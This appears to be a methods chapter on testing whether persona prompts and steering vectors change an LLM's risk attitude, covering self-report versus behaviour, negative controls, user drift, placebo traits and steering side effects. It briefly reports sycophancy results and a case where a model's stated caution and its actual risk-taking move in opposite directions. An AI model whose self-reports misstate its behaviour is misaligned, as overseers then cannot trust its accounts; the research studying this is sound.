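A description in a prompt may still change behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues put the same texts in the system prompt and calculated what share of the combined shift in self-report and behaviour, measured in log-odds, occurred in behaviour. The median share was 0.15 for descriptions of a person and 0.51 for task instructions. A share of 0.15 means that behaviour shifted about 18% as much as self-report (0.15/0.85). The prompts also had much larger effects than the vectors. Even at the highest strength, the thrill-seeking vector had only 7% of the corresponding prompt's effect on behaviour and 21% of the prompt's effect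 on self-report. A cautious persona prompt could therefore change the model's gambles somewhat, but the questionnaire would probably exaggerate the change.

### Removing surface cues from a vector

Random directions are a weak control for shared content. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.012, so a random direction barely overlaps with the direction for any given cue. A vector that only made the model write larger numbers would easily outperform the random directions and be mistaken for a risk-taking vector.

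Kocielnik and colleagues therefore built 12 more directions, each from a contrast set that varied a surface feature. One set contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with "Always turn over few cards". Others contrasted large numbers with small ones, card vocabulary with other vocabulary (holding the count constant), questionnaire format with ordinary prose, or agreement with disagreement on questionnaire items.

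They then removed those directions from each steering vector. For a single surface direction q of length one, the calculation is

v′ = v − (v·q)q

The product v·q measures how much of v lies along q, and subtracting that part leaves a vector with no component along q. To remove 12 directions, the researchers first converted them into perpendicular ones that span the same space, then subtracted v's component along each. They then steered the model with the resulting vector v′ and calculated how much of the original effect remained.

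Without the surface cues, the task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18 to 47%). This figure depends on the averaging method. The ratio of the average effect after removing the cues to the average effect before was 14%, and the median across methods was 17%. In every version of the analysis, the remaining effect did not exceed that of the random directions, even at the highest strength. The same vectors kept about two-thirds of their effect on self-report. Task instructions without the surface cues therefore changed what the model said about itself but not how it played, much as descriptions of a person did.

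Most of the loss came from cues about quantity. The quantity direction, which represented turning over many cards and whose contrast set never mentioned risk, changed behaviour on the card task about one and a half times as much as the vector from the instruction to take maximum risks. The vector from that instruction was also more similar to the quantity direction than to the vector from the stated intention to seek gains. The vocabulary direction had no detectable effect, as expected, since its two sides named the same number of objects.

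Shortening alone does not explain why the vectors lost their effect after the subtraction. The largest cosine between the instruction vector and the direction for many cards was 0.45, in one of the four models. Removing that component leaves √(1 − 0.45²) ≈ 89% of the vector's length. Removing all 12 directions shortens it further, but this illustrates how a modest component can account for much of an effect.

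The lost part may not all be an artefact, because the larger number is always the riskier answer in both games. A researcher could separate risk-taking from a tendency to give larger numbers by asking how many cards the model would leave face down. A vector for larger numbers would then make the model's answers more cautious.

The 12 directions may also have missed some surface cues. If so, the 32% would still overestimate what the instructions do through a risk attitude.

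### Vectors built from the choices they are meant to change

The vectors built from the models' own choices beat the random directions in every behavioural test and kept 74% of their effect after the surface cues were removed. These results do not establish that the vectors contain the model's real attitude to risk, because the researchers built each vector from choices in a game and then tested it on the same game, which is also circular.

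To build one of the vectors, Kocielnik and colleagues ranked 32 boards of the card task by how many cards the unsteered model expected to turn over. They then subtracted the average activation for the lower 16 from the average for the upper 16. Boards with few loss cards and large gains are likely to dominate the upper half, so the vector may represent how favourable a board is as well as willingness to take risks. Steering with it could therefore make the model treat every board as favourable and turn over more cards, with no change in its attitude to risk.

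The results from the second game make this explanation, or a similarly narrow one, more likely. On average, the vectors kept only 7% of their effect (interval 3 to 13%) when the researchers switched games. A vector built from balloon choices changed the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03. The vectors also barely changed the questionnaire results.

A researcher building vectors from behaviour could reduce the problem by controlling for the boards' features. She would predict the number of cards the model will choose from the number of loss cards, the gain and the loss, then rank the boards by the difference between the model's actual choice and this prediction, so that "high" means bolder than the board alone would explain. She would still need to test the vector in another game. She could also ask the steered model to estimate the chance of a loss, which would show whether steering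 had changed its beliefs about the board.

### What near-orthogonal directions show

Kocielnik and colleagues found that the vectors that changed behaviour were nearly orthogonal to the description-based vectors that changed self-report. The cosine of the angle between them was close to zero, so neither had much of a component along the other. They concluded that the gap between self-report and behaviour comes from the model's internal representations, not merely from how researchers ask the questions.

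The researchers tested whether the behavioural and self-report vectors work through a shared component by removing from each behavioural vector everything it had in common with the self-report vectors. The task-instruction vectors kept 97% of their effect on behaviour and the own-choice vectors kept 92%, which rules out a shared component as the explanation.

However, a low cosine between two vectors doesn't show that they correspond to separate traits, because nearly orthogonal vectors can influence the same trait. The instruction and own-choice vectors were nearly orthogonal to each other, yet both increased risk-taking in the card task. Kocielnik and colleagues also cite a search that found more than 800 orthogonal vectors that each made a model write code.

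Vectors that start in different directions can also converge later, as each layer transforms the activations. When the researchers removed the other families' directions from the activations at every layer, instead of from the vector alone, the own-choice vectors kept 40% of their behavioural effect, and the description-based vectors kept about a third of their effect on self-report. The families may therefore share some later processing, which might concern risk or might only produce numerical answers. Removing the 12 surface directions at every layer almost eliminated steering of self-report, but it also changed the unsteered model's answers, so it may have damaged the model's ability to answer.

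Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-report, then reversed the sign of the second. In 77% of these combinations, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions. A researcher could therefore measure more caution on a questionnaire while the model was taking more risks.

### Questionnaires and the replies a model favours

Choices in card games are a narrow kind of behaviour. Song and colleagues looked for persona effects in the replies a model is likely to give users, which are closer to ordinary use. They took 104 real queries with five possible replies each and measured the probability a model assigned to each reply. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how well the replies matched their own thinking, and the ratings linked many of the replies to particular traits or values.

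For this test, Song and colleagues gave seven models eight demographic personas, such as a person over 80 or a right-wing voter. They calculated how each persona shifted ten values and used cosine similarity to compare the pattern with the real differences between those groups in the European Social Survey. A cosine of 1 means the two patterns match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The average cosine was 0.60 on a 40-item values questionnaire and 0.47 on a shorter one, but −0.03 on the replies. The personas changed the probabilities of the replies less than they changed the questionnaire scores, and the changes in the replies did not follow the human pattern. Checking only whether the replies had changed would not have revealed this mismatch.

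Song and colleagues used their human data to address the possibility that the replies and the questionnaires measure different things. People's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they would find similar to their own thinking, including for people whose data the researchers had not used to link replies to values. The two measures are therefore related in humans, though the relationship might be weak.

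The design could also miss a persona's effect because it offers only five replies, and a model might express the persona in a different reply if it wrote its own. The prompt "you are over 80" does not name a value, so the model has to infer what such a person cares about before it can reply accordingly. A prompt that describes caution directly might affect replies more than these personas did.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

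Questionnaires predict a behaviour better when they ask about that exact behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the Big Five Inventory with items based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions predict what they do. One such item reads "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

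The researchers tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 235B, on four behaviours. They varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and correlated self-report with behaviour across about 54 runs of each model. The table gives the average correlations for the specific items.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
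| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card task | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the best Big Five traits correlated at only 0.06 to 0.07 with the first three behaviours. The specific items correlated at 0.40 on average with those three, which is within the range psychologists find between people's intentions and actions.

The models reported similar levels of sycophancy in both conversation arrangements, but their sycophantic behaviour in one did not predict it in the other. The questionnaire named a policy, such as deferring to others when uncertain, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just read about, so the questionnaire acted as a second manipulation. For honesty, behaviour was more consistent between arrangements because it depended less on the questionnaire. For implicit bias, a model consistently produced more stereotypes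 when it reported a stronger intention to avoid them.

Even with specific items, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B had a clearly positive overall correlation between self-report and behaviour in separate conversations. When the researchers replaced the varied sampling settings with 30 persona descriptions, self-reports became more consistent between conversations, but no model that had lacked a positive correlation gained one.

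This is limited evidence about trait manipulations, because a correlation needs variation and changing the random seed barely changes a model's attitude to risk. The 30 characters varied more, but the researchers chose them for general diversity, not for how cautious or bold they were. A stronger manipulation might produce a link between self-description and behaviour that these experiments had little chance of detecting.

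Answers to a specific item such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" predict a model's play in the card game well because the item describes the game. For the same reason, a match between the answer and the play is poor evidence of a general attitude to risk. A researcher who wants a quick forecast should use specific items in a separate conversation. To show that she induced risk aversion, she also needs behaviour that neither the prompt nor the items mention.

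### Whether the model has one attitude to risk

Three things could explain the gap between self-report and behaviour. The model may have no general attitude to risk, only separate tendencies in how it describes itself and how it plays each game. It may have a general attitude that influences ratings and choices through different mechanisms. Or the measures may match so poorly that a real change in attitude appears in one but not in another.

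Poor matching between questionnaires and tasks explains at least part of the gap. In a large study of people that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, risk questionnaires gave similar results, but behavioural tasks correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other, so the same pattern in a language model is not unusual. The own-choice vectors barely carried over between the card and balloon tasks, so even a perfect questionnaire could not have predicted their effects on both. However, direct instructions changed play in most models, so the games were not simply insensitive.

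The steering results are weaker evidence than they seem against a general attitude that affects self-description and behaviour by separate routes. A vector may change only the last steps by which a model produces a self-description and leave the attitude unchanged. This explanation fits the finding that the descriptions had some effect on behaviour when they were in the prompt. It also fits an earlier finding, cited in the steering study, that fine-tuning on risky choices can lead models to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

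None of the methods produced a vector that reliably changed both self-report and behaviour after the surface cues were removed. The simplest explanation for the results from the nine vectors is that these four models have no general attitude to risk. But finding one control that changes ratings and another that changes choices does not rule out a third that changes both. The researchers looked for single directions in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a general attitude might take another form or appear only in larger models.

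An experiment could distinguish these explanations better by using several games, so that the riskier answer is the larger number in some and the smaller number in others. If a manipulation made the model more cautious in all the games and on a reworded questionnaire, separate tendencies would be an unlikely explanation. The experiment could also use a general instruction to avoid risk as a positive control, to show whether bad matching could explain a failure.

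## Testing whether the manipulation changed only the intended trait

A check that measures only the intended trait cannot show that the manipulation changed nothing else, even if the check uses entirely separate material. Suppose a model given a cautious persona passes two such checks by scoring higher on a new questionnaire and holding more spare stock in the simulated warehouse. Its share of safe choices between gambles rises from 50% to 70%. But the persona also makes the model more polite, doubles the length of its answers and worsens its arithmetic. Worse arithmetic could account for much of the 20-point rise, because a model that fails to work out that a coin flip for $100 is worth $50 on average may take a sure $40, which needs no calculation.

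The researcher can add gambles on which caution should make no difference. One such gamble offers a choice between a sure $40 and a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and $60 on tails. The flip pays more either way, so even an extremely risk-averse agent takes it. If the persona raises the share of $40 choices from 2% to 15%, it has changed something besides risk aversion, perhaps the model's arithmetic or its tendency to choose options that involve a coin. This share is a *negative control outcome*, a measurement that should not change under the manipulation. Its increase gives her a reason to doubt that risk aversion produced the whole rise in the main result. She can't correct the main result by subtracting those 13 percentage points, though, since the model may make more mistakes on gambles where the better option is harder to see.

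### How a simulated person can turn into someone else

Epidemiologists use negative control outcomes to find hidden differences between groups of patients. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) applied them to models that simulate people's reactions to a treatment. In a trial with people, a 30-year-old man's athleticism doesn't change when researchers assign him to a fitness coach. A simulated man's athleticism can change, because the model fills in details the prompt left open only after reading the treatment. The model may continue as a serious athlete if the coach talks about exercise in technical terms, because people in such conversations often are, and as someone less active if the coach speaks more generally. Lin and colleagues call this *user drift*.

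Drift can create an effect where none exists. Suppose athletes rate either coach 5 out of 10 and everyone else rates either coach 7, so the choice of coach makes no difference to anyone. The technical coach turns 70% of the simulated users into athletes, and the other coach turns 30% of them into athletes. The average ratings are then 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.6 and 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.4. The technical coach seems worse by 0.8 points, all of it due to the change in who is answering. In general,

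observed effect = true effect + selection bias

where the selection bias is the difference that the change of population would produce by itself. It can have either sign, so it can also hide a real effect.

A persona prompt for a trait also leaves the character's other attributes unspecified. If the researcher writes only that a character is cautious, the model may make him older or poorer too, and a poor man has reasons to take a sure $40 that have little to do with his attitude to risk.

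To measure drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about something the treatment could not have changed, such as race, and compare the answers between conditions. They use the *total variation distance*:

TVD = ½ Σ |P₁(z) − P₀(z)|

Here P₁(z) and P₀(z) are the shares of users who give answer z in the two conditions. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two groups have no answer in common. Suppose the researcher asks her characters for their age group. With a bold persona, 50% answer under 40, 30% answer between 40 and 60, and 20% answer over 60. With a cautious persona, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The distance is ½(0.20 + 0 + 0.20) = 0.20, so a fifth of the answers in one condition would have to change to match the distribution in the other.

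Lin and colleagues point out that the measured distance is too high in small samples, because chance differences in either direction add to it. If two answers are equally likely in both conditions and the researcher collects 30 answers per condition, the expected distance is about 0.10 even though the true distance is zero. With five equally likely answers, it is about 0.21. Averaging over many personas makes the figure more precise but does not reduce the bias. In the age example, noise alone would give about 0.14 with 30 answers per condition and 0.025 with 1,000. The researcher can estimate this noise level by shuffling the condition labels and recomputing the distance.

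Lin and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment on six models, including Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 3 Flash. In a survey experiment, simulated Americans read a statement for strict border enforcement or one for giving illegal immigration lower priority, then said how much priority the issue deserved. The negative controls were citizenship, race, party, ideology and the answers to five other policy questions. In the recommender experiments, an agent talked a book or film up or down, and the user rated how likely they were to read or watch it. For most models, the researchers used 100 personas, with 30 trials per persona, and asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation.

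Every model except GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B drifted in every setting. Those two gave nearly the same answers across conditions in the film experiment. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models infer less about the user from the conversation and so drift less. If so, the problem may not go away as models improve. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash are less certain because it was tested with only 10 personas and 5 trials each. With so little data, noise can produce a distance of about 0.25 on an evenly split two-answer question.

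Among the controls, a change in the answers on race is much better evidence of drift than a change in the answers on terrorism. Reading a statement about immigration can't change a real person's race, but it might change their view of how urgent terrorism is, particularly since one of the statements mentioned national security.

The remedy is to write the missing attributes into the persona so that both conditions share them. After each round, Lin and colleagues asked every simulated user about two more attributes in both conditions, picked one set of answers at random and added it to that user's description. In the survey, the distance fell over the rounds, and the estimated effect of the statement changed at first, then settled. The order of the attributes mattered, since region, income, education and marital status made drift worse at first in several models, whereas religion and questions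 about the topic itself reduced it. In the book and film experiments, many models improved, but GPT-OSS-20B hardly did.

Adding attributes can't guarantee that the two groups are alike, since a relevant one may still be missing, and each addition narrows the range of people in the simulation. The added attributes can also overlap with the measures used to test the result, as happens with manipulation checks. For example, the cable news channel a person watches most nearly reveals their political party, which was one of the negative controls. The distance between the groups could fall on that control while unspecified attributes continued to drift. A researcher who fixes her characters' ages should therefore judge the result by something else, such as their income.

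### Asking for no preference

Fixing an attribute is simple if the character has a definite preference. Many people have none, and a researcher may want to say so. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested whether models can follow such an instruction. They changed a simulated user's attitude to risk and asked about something unrelated, such as whether the user would pick a phone case in vivid tangerine or muted pewter. The prompt dealt with the user's colour preference in one of three ways:

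- **Unspecified:** it did not mention colour.
- **Directional:** it gave a preference, such as a strong liking for muted finishes.
- **Neutral:** it stated that the user had "no consistent leaning in color saturation".

A neutral user may prefer one colour, as long as how often it picks each colour stays the same when the attitude to risk changes. Ren and colleagues measured the change with the total variation distance, which for two options is the difference in the probability of choosing one of them. If a risk-seeking user picks tangerine 70% of the time and a risk-averse user picks it 40% of the time, the distance is 0.30. They counted a distance above 0.15 as a shift. For the open models, they read the probabilities directly, which avoids the upward bias from small samples.

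The main test used 477 held-out "worlds", each combining a question with numerical rules for what the user values. Under those rules, the attribute the researchers varied should not affect the unrelated choice. Across five models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, choices shifted in 0% to 3.6% of worlds when the prompt gave a direction and in 37.7% to 76.3% when it stated neutrality.

The worlds were only partly held out. Of their 40 question texts, 39 also appeared in the set that Ren and colleagues had used to choose their prompt format, so mostly just the numbers in the rules were new. They therefore wrote 200 new items as well. On the 160 items about unrelated choices, 51% to 81% still shifted under stated neutrality, depending on the model, while at most 1 of 320 comparisons shifted under a stated direction. The result clearly doesn't depend on the reused texts.

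The shifts under stated neutrality went in the same direction as those with no instruction in 1,237 of the 1,240 cases where both exceeded 0.15. The models apparently kept an association between boldness and bright colours that the prompt had told them to drop. The similar intensity of boldness and bright colours is only part of the explanation. Changing a user's patience also shifted preferences between horizontal and vertical layouts, neither of which is obviously more intense. When the options were red and blue of equal saturation, two models hardly shifted, while two others shifted on more than four-fifths of the items.

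### A label that changes the estimated effect of risk aversion

A shift in a model's preference for phone-case colours would matter to someone who studies gambles only if colour also affected the model's choices between gambles. Ren and colleagues had models choose between two investment funds for a user with no colour preference, and stated that the brochure colours were random. They estimated the effect of the risk persona as the probability of choosing the volatile fund with a risk-seeking persona minus the probability with a risk-averse one. The effect averaged 0.950 when the volatile fund had the vivid label and the stable fund the muted one, and 0.695 when they swapped the labels. The returns stayed the same, so a meaningless label changed the estimate by 25.5 percentage points.

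The average combines three models with a large gap and two in which the gap was close to zero or slightly negative. A researcher could present every pair of funds both ways round and average the results, which here gives about 0.82. This cancels the part of the bias that reverses with the labels, but in four of the models the balanced estimate was still less than 90% of the estimate without any colours. Leaving the colours out is better, which for the gamble study means describing the options plainly, without names like "Adventure Fund".

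The models had understood the prompt. They identified the more volatile fund 99% of the time, and the two models with the clearest mismatch, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B, correctly reported that the user had no colour preference at least 97% of the time. Those two also did not judge the vividly labelled fund to be riskier, but the label still changed their choices.

Even when the model correctly reports the user's colour preference, the sentence about risk can shift unrelated choices. The model needs only the sentence about colour to report the preference, but it chooses an option by comparing each one with everything it has read about the user, including the sentence about risk. Ren and colleagues tested this by interfering with *attention*, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens as it processes later ones. When they blocked attention from the options and the question to the sentence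 about risk, the shifts in unrelated choices fell by 72% to 88%, and reports of neutrality stayed at least 97.7% accurate. Blocking attention from the neutrality sentence to the sentence about risk made the shifts larger in most models.

A stated direction works because it affects the choice much more than the persona does. Suppose a change from low to high risk-seeking moves the log-odds of choosing tangerine from −1.5 to 1.5, which raises the probability from 18% to 82%. If a strong preference for muted colours then subtracts 8 from the log-odds in both cases, the probability is below 0.2% either way. The shift in probability almost disappears, even though the persona still moves the log-odds by 3. In the actual models, a stated direction moved the log-odds by 6 to 37 and also weakened the persona's effect on them. The neutrality sentence favoured neither option, so even a weak association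 could decide the choice.

If the unmanipulated model already has a strong preference on a negative control, its answers will stay the same whether or not the induced persona influences them. Researchers should therefore choose controls on which the unmanipulated model is undecided, so that its answers can shift in either direction.

Other remedies also had drawbacks. Telling models to keep unrelated preferences fixed, or giving them long life stories, did not reliably remove the shifts. A stated preference for muted colours made some models less willing to take risks in the sales decisions that Ren and colleagues used to test the risk persona. Qwen3-32B kept only 82% of the persona's intended effect in those decisions. Blocking a fifth of the attention heads lowered the average distance from 0.328 to 0.096 but left only 52% of the intended effect. The intended and unintended effects seem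 to share a route through the model.

These detailed tests used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues also queried eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, through their providers' APIs. Those models also shifted when the prompt left the unrelated attribute unspecified, but a shift in that condition breaks no instruction. The size of the neutrality problem in the strongest models is therefore less certain.

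### Placebo traits

A negative control outcome tests the same manipulation with a different measure. A researcher can also keep the original measure and give the model a trait that should have nothing to do with the task. She can use random directions as this control for steering vectors, and a *placebo trait* for persona prompts.

In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) studied how few traits are needed to reproduce how people play economic games. They gave GPT-4.1 profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", had it play ten game roles, and looked for the profile that best matched each of 1,734 people. The matching error is the average gap between the model's choices and the person's, as a share of the range of possible choices. They also included five placebos: preferring the colour orange, the amount of milk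 in one's coffee, interest in cloud shapes, enjoying the sound of rain and liking the smell of old books.

Without any profile, the median error was 0.288. The best single trait from their main list of five, which included altruism and risk aversion, brought it down to 0.132. This looks like strong support for that trait until one sees that the best placebo also improved the fit substantially. (The placebo comparison used three levels of each trait instead of five, so its figures are not directly comparable with these.)

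The placebo helped because the procedure picks the best of several profiles for each person, so any trait that makes the model's answers vary would have reduced the error. Suppose people's choices in a game are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the model without a profile always answers 50, which gives an average error of 25. Now suppose three levels of "milk in coffee" happen to make the model answer 30, 50 and 70. If the researcher gives each person whichever level comes closest, the average error drops to 11, even though people's taste in coffee had no connection to their choices.

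The content of the traits did matter once Jackson and colleagues combined several. Adding more placebos soon stopped helping, and with two or more traits, the economic traits gave the best fit. The evidence for those traits is therefore their advantage over the placebos, which is smaller than their advantage over the model without a profile. In a separate analysis, risk aversion alone brought the model closer to the distribution of human choices in every game, even the Dictator Game, which involves no uncertainty. Some of that improvement may have come from variation itself rather than from risk aversion.

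A placebo effect means something different in an experiment that does not select profiles to fit anyone. Suppose the cautious persona raises safe choices by 20 points, and five placebo personas change them by −3, 1, 2, 4 and 6 points. The placebo average, 2 points, estimates the effect of adding any description. The standard deviation, 3.4 points, indicates how much an arbitrary description can change the result by accident. The cautious persona's effect is far outside that range, so its content very probably matters. If the placebos had averaged 15 points, three-quarters of the effect would not have depended on the description being about caution, and the headline result should be the 5-point difference.

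That subtraction assumes the placebos don't affect caution. Ren and colleagues found that boldness is associated with vivid colours in many models, so a preference for orange may suggest a bold character, and the smell of old books may suggest a careful one. A placebo like that changes choices partly through caution, so subtracting its effect would remove some of what the researcher wants to measure. She can also give the placebo personas the caution questionnaire and drop any that change the score. Using several placebos helps too, because they are unlikely to all share an association.

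Placebos are also useful when a profile contains numbers. "Risk Aversion: 5 out of 5" and "Amount of milk in coffee: 5 out of 5" both contain a high number. If both make the model give larger answers in a game, the number may be the cause, rather than the trait.

A placebo effect of zero makes it unlikely that adding just any persona would have produced the result, but it doesn't establish specificity. A fondness for rain doesn't make a model polite or long-winded, so politeness and length remain possible explanations. The researcher can test these explanations with a prompt that asks only for politeness and long answers. If that prompt makes the model as polite and verbose as the cautious persona did but raises safe choices by only 1 point, politeness and length explain little of the 20-point increase.

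### Loss of ability

Reduced ability is perhaps the most common rival explanation for a steering effect, because adding a large vector to the activations can disrupt much more than one trait. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced SteerScope, a set of 15 measures for evaluating steering, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They compared 23 methods, including prompts and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

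GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the target concept, for fluency, and for relevance to the user's request. Standard tests covered language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and following precise instructions. Others measured bias, truthfulness, and whether the model refused harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. For every score, Yang and colleagues subtracted the steered model's result from the unsteered model's result on the same questions. They then put eleven of these differences on a common scale and averaged them to measure overall side effects.

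Stronger steering usually made the concept clearer but also increased the side effects. Any activation-steering method that expressed the concept more clearly than a written prompt also caused more side effects overall. The table gives results for the smaller model, using one fixed strength for each method with a strength setting. All figures are changes on the 0-to-2 scale, and the last column averages Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

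| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance in English | Loss of relevance in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights | 1.08 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR, a learned direction whose strength varies by token | 1.31 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| DiffMean, the mean difference across a contrast set | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

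DiffMean is the usual method for making a steering vector. In English, it lost 0.84 points of relevance for every point it gained in concept expression (0.265/0.314), compared with 0.12 for the prompt. In the other languages, its gain was almost the same, but its losses more than doubled. A researcher who measured side effects on one kind of input and the outcome on another could therefore miss most of the losses.

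The figures are not estimates for risk aversion, because the concepts came from a list of features found inside Gemma models and many have little in common with a personality trait. A model that has to mention an unrelated concept in every answer will drift away from the question, so some loss of relevance comes with the task. The average of eleven losses can also hide a severe loss in one of them, and for a study of gambles, the loss in mathematics matters far more than the average. Still, both models showed the same basic trade-off, so a researcher who steers with a difference of means should expect some side effects unless her own tests show otherwise.

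Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the concept. When they reversed the vector, the improvements vanished or turned into losses. The side effects were partly specific to the vector's direction, so steering with random vectors would not have revealed them. The researcher should measure ability with the same vector and strength she uses in the main test, and in both directions.

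When the induced trait is caution, measured by choices between gambles and sure sums, the most useful ability test is the arithmetic that the gambles require. The researcher can show the model each gamble and ask for its average payoff instead of a choice. If the share of correct answers falls from 98% to 90% after the manipulation, worse arithmetic could explain a rise of roughly 8 percentage points in safe choices, assuming each new mistake leads the model to take the sure sum instead of the gamble. A 20-point rise would need another cause as well. This limit is approximate because a model may calculate correctly when asked to but not when choosing.

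She can also compare results at different strengths of the manipulation. If safe choices rise at a low strength while arithmetic accuracy holds steady, lost ability is an unlikely cause. If the two change together at every strength, she cannot tell from this comparison whether the trait or lost ability caused the safe choices, and the gambles with an obviously better option become the deciding test.

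### Different vectors, same trait score

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that behaviour alone can't justify calling the vector the model's "risk-aversion direction", even if it passes all of these tests, because many different vectors would have produced the same behaviour.

The argument starts from an approximation. A small push to the activations changes the model's *logits*, the scores from which it computes the probability of each next token, roughly in proportion:

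logits with steering ≈ logits without steering + αJv

The Jacobian J is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each activation on each logit. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ to the steering vector v does not change the output. The same is true of any multiple of v₀, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors, and they can point in very different directions. For example, in a model with three activations whose output depends only on the first two, the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 5) have identical effects, although the cosine of the angle between them is only 0.27.

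The proof assumes that the network is smooth enough for the approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out differences in the trait, and that steering has some effect on the output. It also assumes that J has directions with no effect on the output, which is less secure than the paper suggests. The vocabulary is much larger than the number of activations, so J's dimensions don't guarantee that such directions exist. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may have one on another. To estimate how many inert directions there are, the authors measured how activations vary across 200 prompts and found that about 60 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B carried nearly all the variation. But a direction in which activations vary little may still affect the output when steered, and the authors acknowledge that they did not verify that low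 variation means no effect.

The experiments are therefore the better evidence. For five traits, including politeness and agreeableness, the authors added a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector and scored the output with classifiers. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B, below the authors' 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. Vectors from two different methods also gave similar scores, even when their cosine was as low as −0.54, but this test compared two steered models, whose scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. In another test, on prompts like those used to build the vectors, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the authors attribute to noisy classifiers.

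With the formality vector in Qwen, steering changed the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length changed them by a further 40.9. The formality classifier gave similar scores, even though the model assigned quite different probabilities to its next words. So the experiments support only the claim that a trait score often can't distinguish between vectors that affect the output differently, which is narrower than the claim in the proof.

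Two vectors that produce the same trait score may still differ in their other effects, and this matters for a study of specificity. The choice between them would make no difference if they had exactly the same effect on every output, but one might also damage the model's arithmetic. The trait score would not reveal this damage, but a negative control outcome, such as accuracy on arithmetic problems, could.

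Jackson and colleagues similarly note that raising "Altruism" from 3 to 4 in a prompt may not change the trait people mean by that word, and may change several things at once. In either case, researchers have to name the trait based on the pattern of results. For example, several different changes would make a model prefer a sure $40 to a coin flip for $100, but they lead to different results on other tasks.

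| What the manipulation changed | $40, or a coin flip for $100 or nothing | $40, or a coin flip for $100 or $60 | $5, or a 75% chance of $600 | Stated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion as defined by the utility function | $40 | Coin flip | Gamble | Unchanged |
| Avoidance of anything uncertain | $40 | $40 | $5 | Unchanged |
| Pessimism about the odds | $40 | Coin flip | Gamble | Lower |
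| Worse arithmetic, with the sure sum as a fallback | Often $40 | Sometimes $40 | Sometimes $5 | Unchanged |

A researcher who has only the first column can report that her manipulation increased safe choices, but she needs the other three columns to call the change risk aversion.

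## Keeping the tuning of the manipulation separate from its test

A manipulation rarely works at the first attempt. If a cautious prompt hardly changes the questionnaire score, the researcher rewords it. If she is steering, she drops the contrast-set answers that a judge rates as not cautious enough, then tries different layers and strengths and keeps the combination with the highest rating. Each of these choices relies on a trait instrument, so she ends up with the manipulation that scores highest on that instrument. Its score on the same instrument will tend to overstate how risk-averse the model has become.

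Checking a manipulation can easily turn into tuning it. In *Inducing Personality in LLM-Based Honeypot Agents*, Newsham, Hyland and Prince (2025) built simulated office workers to deceive hackers. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo prompts such as "Imagine you are an extraverted person", followed by words like "outgoing" and "energetic", and checked the prompts with a Big Five inventory. The extraversion score rose from 3.65 to 4.67 out of 5. They used a separate outcome measure, the daily schedules that the model wrote for each character.

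Newsham and colleagues used the inventory only as a check, but they suggest that researchers could also use it to choose the words in the prompt, either to strengthen the effect or to reduce changes in other traits. Their conscientiousness prompt, for example, also raised agreeableness from 3.39 to 4.28. A researcher who swapped words until agreeableness returned to 3.39 might have a better prompt, but she could no longer cite the agreeableness score as evidence that the prompt is specific to conscientiousness, because she chose the words to produce that score.

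They also mention tuning the t-score, the difference between two means divided by its standard error. This is risky because the t-score also rises when answers become more uniform. With five runs per condition and a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of only 0.2 points gives t ≈ 3.2, which is statistically significant.

### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure used as a target for optimisation tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four kinds, of which three fit the tuning of a manipulation:

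- **Regressional:** a score reflects the trait plus something else, such as luck, and picking the highest score selects for both.
- **Extremal:** a score tracks the trait in ordinary text but not in the strange text that a model may write under very strong steering.
- **Causal:** cautious people often use words like "careful", so the words predict caution, but making a model use them more often need not make it more cautious.

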